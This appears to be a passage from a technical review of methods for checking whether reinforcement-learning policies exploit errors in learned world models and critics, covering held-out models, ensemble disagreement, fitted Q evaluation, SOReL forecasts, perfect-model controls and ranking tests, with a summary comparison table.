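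Spieler and Behnke found a similar problem with a critic on a simulated dog-running task. They trained one agent without a planner, and its critic had small value errors on the agent's own policy, which performed poorly. They then used the same critic to evaluate episodes from a much stronger policy. The critic greatly underestimated the returns and gave almost the same value in every episode, probably because it had never trained on such good behaviour. A learned model can fail in the same way, since its training data may contain little of what a better policy would do.

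### Tests that use only the recorded data

#### Scoring the policy in another model

One test is to train a second model on data that the first model never saw, then run the finished policy in it. The second model can make different mistakes, so a policy that relies on the first model's errors should do worse in it. Kurutach and colleagues tried held-out starting states instead, but these leave the model's errors unchanged.

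This reveals less when the two models' errors are more similar. In the earlier example, all hundred policies really earn 300, but the highest predicted return was about 325. A second model with independent errors of the same typical size would predict about 300 for that policy on average, which reveals the full 25-point overestimate. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model would predict about 320 on average, which reveals only 5 of the 25 points.

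High correlations are likely when both models learn from the same incomplete records, such as a dataset that omits most failures. Splitting the data also gives each model less to learn from.

#### Disagreement along the policy's rollouts

An engineer can also track the ensemble's disagreement along the policy's own rollouts. This test needs no extra data, but it measures uncertainty rather than the model gap.

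Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether ensemble disagreement can predict real failures. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using distance readings in 32 directions. At each step, a planner compared 50 candidate action sequences of ten steps. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a real collision was only 0.11. The collision rate was 26% with no penalty on disagreement, 30% with a penalty weight of 1 and 34% with a weight of 5. Each rate came from 200 episodes, so chance could explain part of the rise, but the penalty didn't reduce collisions.

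Wang's explanation is that the networks disagree where the next state is hard to predict, while collisions happen at the edges of obstacles, which may be quite predictable. A small network trained on past collisions was a much better guide than this disagreement and reduced the collision rate to 14%. Wang limits the finding to tasks where the agent can't observe everything and costs change abruptly.

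The experiment doesn't directly test for exploitation. Without a penalty, the planner minimised only its distance from the goal, so it could have driven into an obstacle even if the model had correctly predicted the collision. The results show that low disagreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but not how well disagreement tracks the model gap.

In the same study, ordinary prediction error was also a poor guide. The least accurate of four models had twice the error of the most accurate, but their collision rates were 14% and 12%. The ensemble was the second most accurate, yet the planner collided in 38% of episodes when using it.

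Disagreement did much better on the running dog. Spieler and Behnke measured how much five critics disagreed in each episode and found a rank correlation with the return of −0.93 when the policy acted alone and −0.80 when their planner was used. The rank correlation with the size of the value error was weaker, at 0.68 and 0.46 respectively. These figures measure disagreement among critics, so they provide little evidence about errors that the model passes on to all five. Wang recommends checking any such signal against real outcomes before relying on it, which again requires real data.

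#### Fitted Q evaluation

Estimating a policy's return from data that other policies collected is called off-policy evaluation. One method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a new critic for the finished policy on recorded transitions, without a learned model. It repeats the update

$$Q_{i+1}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

with the policy held fixed. An engineer can compare the result with the return from long model rollouts. A large difference shows that at least one of the estimates is wrong, but not which one.

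Wissmann and colleagues found that fitted Q evaluation did much worse than model rollouts in a pole-balancing experiment. Their data were 20,000 transitions from a random policy, which dropped the pole after about 22 steps on average. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and model rollouts of 1,000 steps, then measured the true returns in the simulator.

| Method | Typical error | Correlation with true return |
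|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 26.1 | 0.70 |
| Model rollouts | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| Network trained on the rollout estimates | 6.4 | 0.98 |

(The typical error is the root mean square. No return can exceed 100 in this task.)

The last row shows that the critic's network could represent the values, so the problem was how fitted Q evaluation trained it. Like other model-free offline methods, fitted Q evaluation bootstraps from the values of actions that may be rare in the data. An engineer who trusted it here would have had reason to doubt a good model, because the two estimates differed.

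Wissmann and colleagues also used the rollout estimates to train policies. On average, 23.3% of training iterations produced a policy that balanced the pole in every test, compared with 3.8% for the usual bootstrapped updates. Training a policy is a harder test of the model, because the policy could have learned to exploit the model's errors. But the task's physics are simple, which probably helped the model to generalise. Although the data contained no upright poles near the ends of the track, a pole falls in much the same way wherever the cart is.

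The two methods can also agree on a wrong value. The earlier dataset on the risky action kept 20 successes but only nine failures, so fitted Q evaluation would estimate the action's value at 0.9 × 10 × 20/29, or about 6.2. A model trained on the same data would give the same estimate, but the true value is 1.8.

Another approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of the 20 actions in an episode, that episode gets a weight of about a million, so a handful of episodes can determine the estimate. Weighting also can't show what happens when the new policy takes actions that don't appear in the recorded data.

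#### Forecasting the return from many models

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose SOReL, a method that forecasts a policy's real return before it is deployed. SOReL treats the members of an ensemble as samples from the range of environments that could have produced the data. It trains the policy across these sampled environments and uses the median return over many rollouts as its forecast. The spread of returns indicates how far to trust the forecast.

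The method also checks whether the ensemble is overconfident. It estimates a quantity called the posterior information loss, which for the usual Gaussian models has two parts:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathcal{E} + \mathcal{V}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the spread of the members around that average, both scaled by the predicted noise. The two should be small and roughly equal. If the error is much larger than the spread, the members agree on wrong predictions. This check can catch shared mistakes that measuring disagreement alone would miss.

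Fellows and colleagues prove that the loss limits how far the policy's real return can fall short of the best possible one. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible shortfall, then

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; 2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{I}^{\pi}}{1-\gamma}\right)}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound limits the shortfall to about 20% of the maximum when the loss is 0.0001, but rules out nothing once the loss exceeds about 0.003. The bound also uses the largest loss over all policies, measured on the states each policy would visit in the real environment. In practice, SOReL estimates the error on the recorded data, so an ensemble can pass the check and still be wrong in states the new policy visits.

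Fellows and colleagues tested the forecasts in five simulated environments, using datasets they collected to cover a broad range of behaviour. On HalfCheetah, counting only the cases where the ensemble passed its check, the average error was 120 points, against 470 for fitted Q evaluation. On Hopper, the errors were 70 and 550. With small HalfCheetah datasets, the ensemble failed the check, which correctly indicated that the forecasts were unreliable. On Hopper, the ensemble passed, but the range of predicted returns stayed wide.

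A companion method, TOReL, uses the forecasts only to choose settings for other offline algorithms, so they can be too high or too low as long as better settings receive higher forecasts. TOReL's forecasts had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. In a comparison with off-policy evaluation on ten tasks, TOReL met both criteria on six, fitted Q evaluation on four, and importance sampling on one.

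#### What the data cannot settle

All these tests weaken where the dataset has no coverage. If it contains only the safe action, the records would be identical whether the risky action succeeded 20% or 90% of the time, so any calculation on them would give the same answer. A forecast for the risky action then depends on how the networks happen to generalise, or on what the designer assumed.

Where the dataset has limited coverage, a test can at most indicate that data are missing. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that value estimates are inherently biased when coverage is limited, and they expect the ensemble's spread to rise in such regions. This is reasonable, but networks with similar designs can also extrapolate in similar ways, which could keep the spread low, and the dataset can't show whether they have.

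### Replacing the model to find the fault

If a simulator of the true environment is available, researchers can use it in place of the learned model. Running a finished policy in the simulator lets them measure the model gap. Training the policy there instead, as Sims and colleagues did, lets them see how much of a failure remains without model error.

Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) used a perfect-model control in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* to study value expansion, the technique that CBOP builds on. They trained agents on five tasks with a learned model and with the simulator as the perfect model, using horizons of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps and five random seeds.

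Longer horizons badly hurt performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah when the agent used the learned model, and at 30 steps it failed to solve HalfCheetah. They generally helped when the simulator replaced the learned model, so model error must have caused the damage. But most of the benefit came from the first five or ten steps. Extending the horizon to 20 or 30 steps added little, and at 30 steps performance fell slightly on HalfCheetah and the walker, so the method also has limits that don't come from model error.

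A perfect-model control, which trains a second agent with the true dynamics in place of the learned model, shows that model error affects performance, but not that the policy exploited the error. Inaccurate predictions can also hurt performance by making the critic's targets too noisy to learn from. The two agents also train on different transitions and end up with different policies, so the difference between their real returns does not measure either policy's model gap.

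For a physical robot there is no simulator of the true environment, but the policy can be tested in a second simulator instead. The study of adaptive rollout truncation, for example, tested its ANYmal policies in a reference simulator. A policy that relies on errors specific to the learned model will probably fail there. But the test won't detect a policy exploiting an error that the simulator shares with the learned model, such as too much grip between foot and floor.

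Replacing single transitions can locate the fault more precisely. *Events, Not Pixels* compared 60-step rollouts in Atari world models with real play using the same actions. Across 44 reliable combinations of model and game data, replacing the transitions around real rewards and episode ends removed a median of 70% of the error in the return. Replacing the same number of random transitions removed 17%, and replacing those with the largest pixel errors removed 15%.

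Correcting every transition except those around real events can reveal rewards that the model invented. In Boxing, one model predicted an average return of 6.67 when the true figure was 2.31. Correcting the transitions around real events removed 12% of the error, while correcting the others removed 72%. The fault found can depend on how rewards are read, however. These results used a separate network to read rewards from the images. With the model's own reward predictor, most of the error lay around the real events instead.

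These rollouts followed recorded actions, so they measured the model's errors but not whether a policy had learned to exploit them. Repeating the rollouts with a trained policy's actions would come closer to testing this, provided the real environment could reproduce the same starting states.

### Testing the ranking

A ranking test compares the predicted and real returns of several policies or plans to find the value inversions that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses to define exploitation. The simplest score is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, where random guessing would get 50%.

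A model can do well on this score even if it ranks the worst policy first. Suppose it does so but orders the other nine of ten policies correctly. Only nine of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order, so the model scores 80%, but training would favour the worst policy. Researchers should therefore also report regret, the difference in real return between the best policy and the one the model ranks first.

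*Events, Not Pixels* measured both. From each of 150 game states, the researchers ranked eight plans by their returns in the model, then played out all eight in the real game. On Pong, a model that made a single deterministic prediction put exactly half of the pairs of plans in the right order, no better than guessing. A diffusion model, which generates predictions by removing noise, got 61% right. In the seven combinations of model and game that passed the reliability checks, replacing the transitions around real events lowered the median regret from 0.565 to 0.141, on a normalised scale where zero means choosing the best plan. Errors at these few transitions had therefore changed which plan ranked highest in the model.

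#### Testing the critic's ranking separately

When a critic ranks the options, a test must separate the critic's mistakes from the model's. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, did this with a language-model agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each step, the agent proposed four actions. The researchers tried each distinct action in a copy of the game, and the critic estimated the chance of success from the resulting state.

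A test of the critic's ranking compared actions by how often three continuations from each succeeded. Among 195 pairs of actions with different success rates, the critic ordered only 57% correctly. But the agent succeeded 70.4% of the time when it always took the action whose real next state the critic valued most, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common action among its four proposals.

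The two results are compatible because most of the critic's mistakes involved pairs of actions that it valued nearly equally. It ordered 53% of pairs correctly in the half where its values differed least, and 71% in the quarter where they differed most. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly.

Three continuations also give a very noisy measure of the true order. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, the better one will have the higher count in only about 63% of the pairs whose counts differ, so even a perfect critic would score only about 63% on those pairs.

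This experiment tests the critic's ordering, not the model's, because the next states came from the real game. When Gao and colleagues replaced them with states that a learned model predicted, the agent succeeded in 66.4% of games. The four-point drop is a rough estimate of how much using the model lowered the success rate. Much of the drop may come from not updating the list of available actions, since the agent succeeded in 65.3% of games when the critic saw the true observation with the old list.

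The model predicted only one step ahead here, and the agent continued from the real state each time, so errors could not build up. The policy also could not adapt to the model's mistakes. In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the policy for one epoch on the choices that the model and critic preferred. Its real success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%, so this small amount of optimisation evidently caused no harmful exploitation. Longer training against a fixed model would be a harder test.

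### The tests compared

| Test | What it measures | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy in the model and the environment | Model gap of that policy | Real episodes | How the model ranks other policies |
| Critic's estimate against long model rollouts | Critic error | The learned model | The model gap |
| Critic's estimate against the real return | Total error | Real episodes | Errors that cancel |
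| Held-out model | The part of the model gap that comes from one model's own errors | Data kept back for a second model | Errors that both models share |
| Ensemble disagreement along rollouts | Uncertainty, as an indirect sign of a model gap | An ensemble | Errors on which the members agree |
| Fitted Q evaluation against model rollouts | Difference between two estimates of the real return | Recorded transitions | Which estimate is wrong, and errors in both |
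| Forecast from many models | Likely real return, and so the likely model gap | Broad data and a well-calibrated ensemble | Errors outside the data |
| Perfect model during training | Effect of model error on training | A simulator of the true environment | Whether the policy exploited the error |
| Second simulator | Difference in return between two models | An independent simulator | Errors that both share |
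| Replacing single transitions | Where the model gap arises | Real transitions for the same actions | Whether a policy learned to use the errors, if the actions are recorded ones |
| Ranking policies or plans | The model's ranking | Real returns for several options | Options outside the test |
| Ranking real next states | The critic's ranking | An environment that can restart from any state | All errors in the model |
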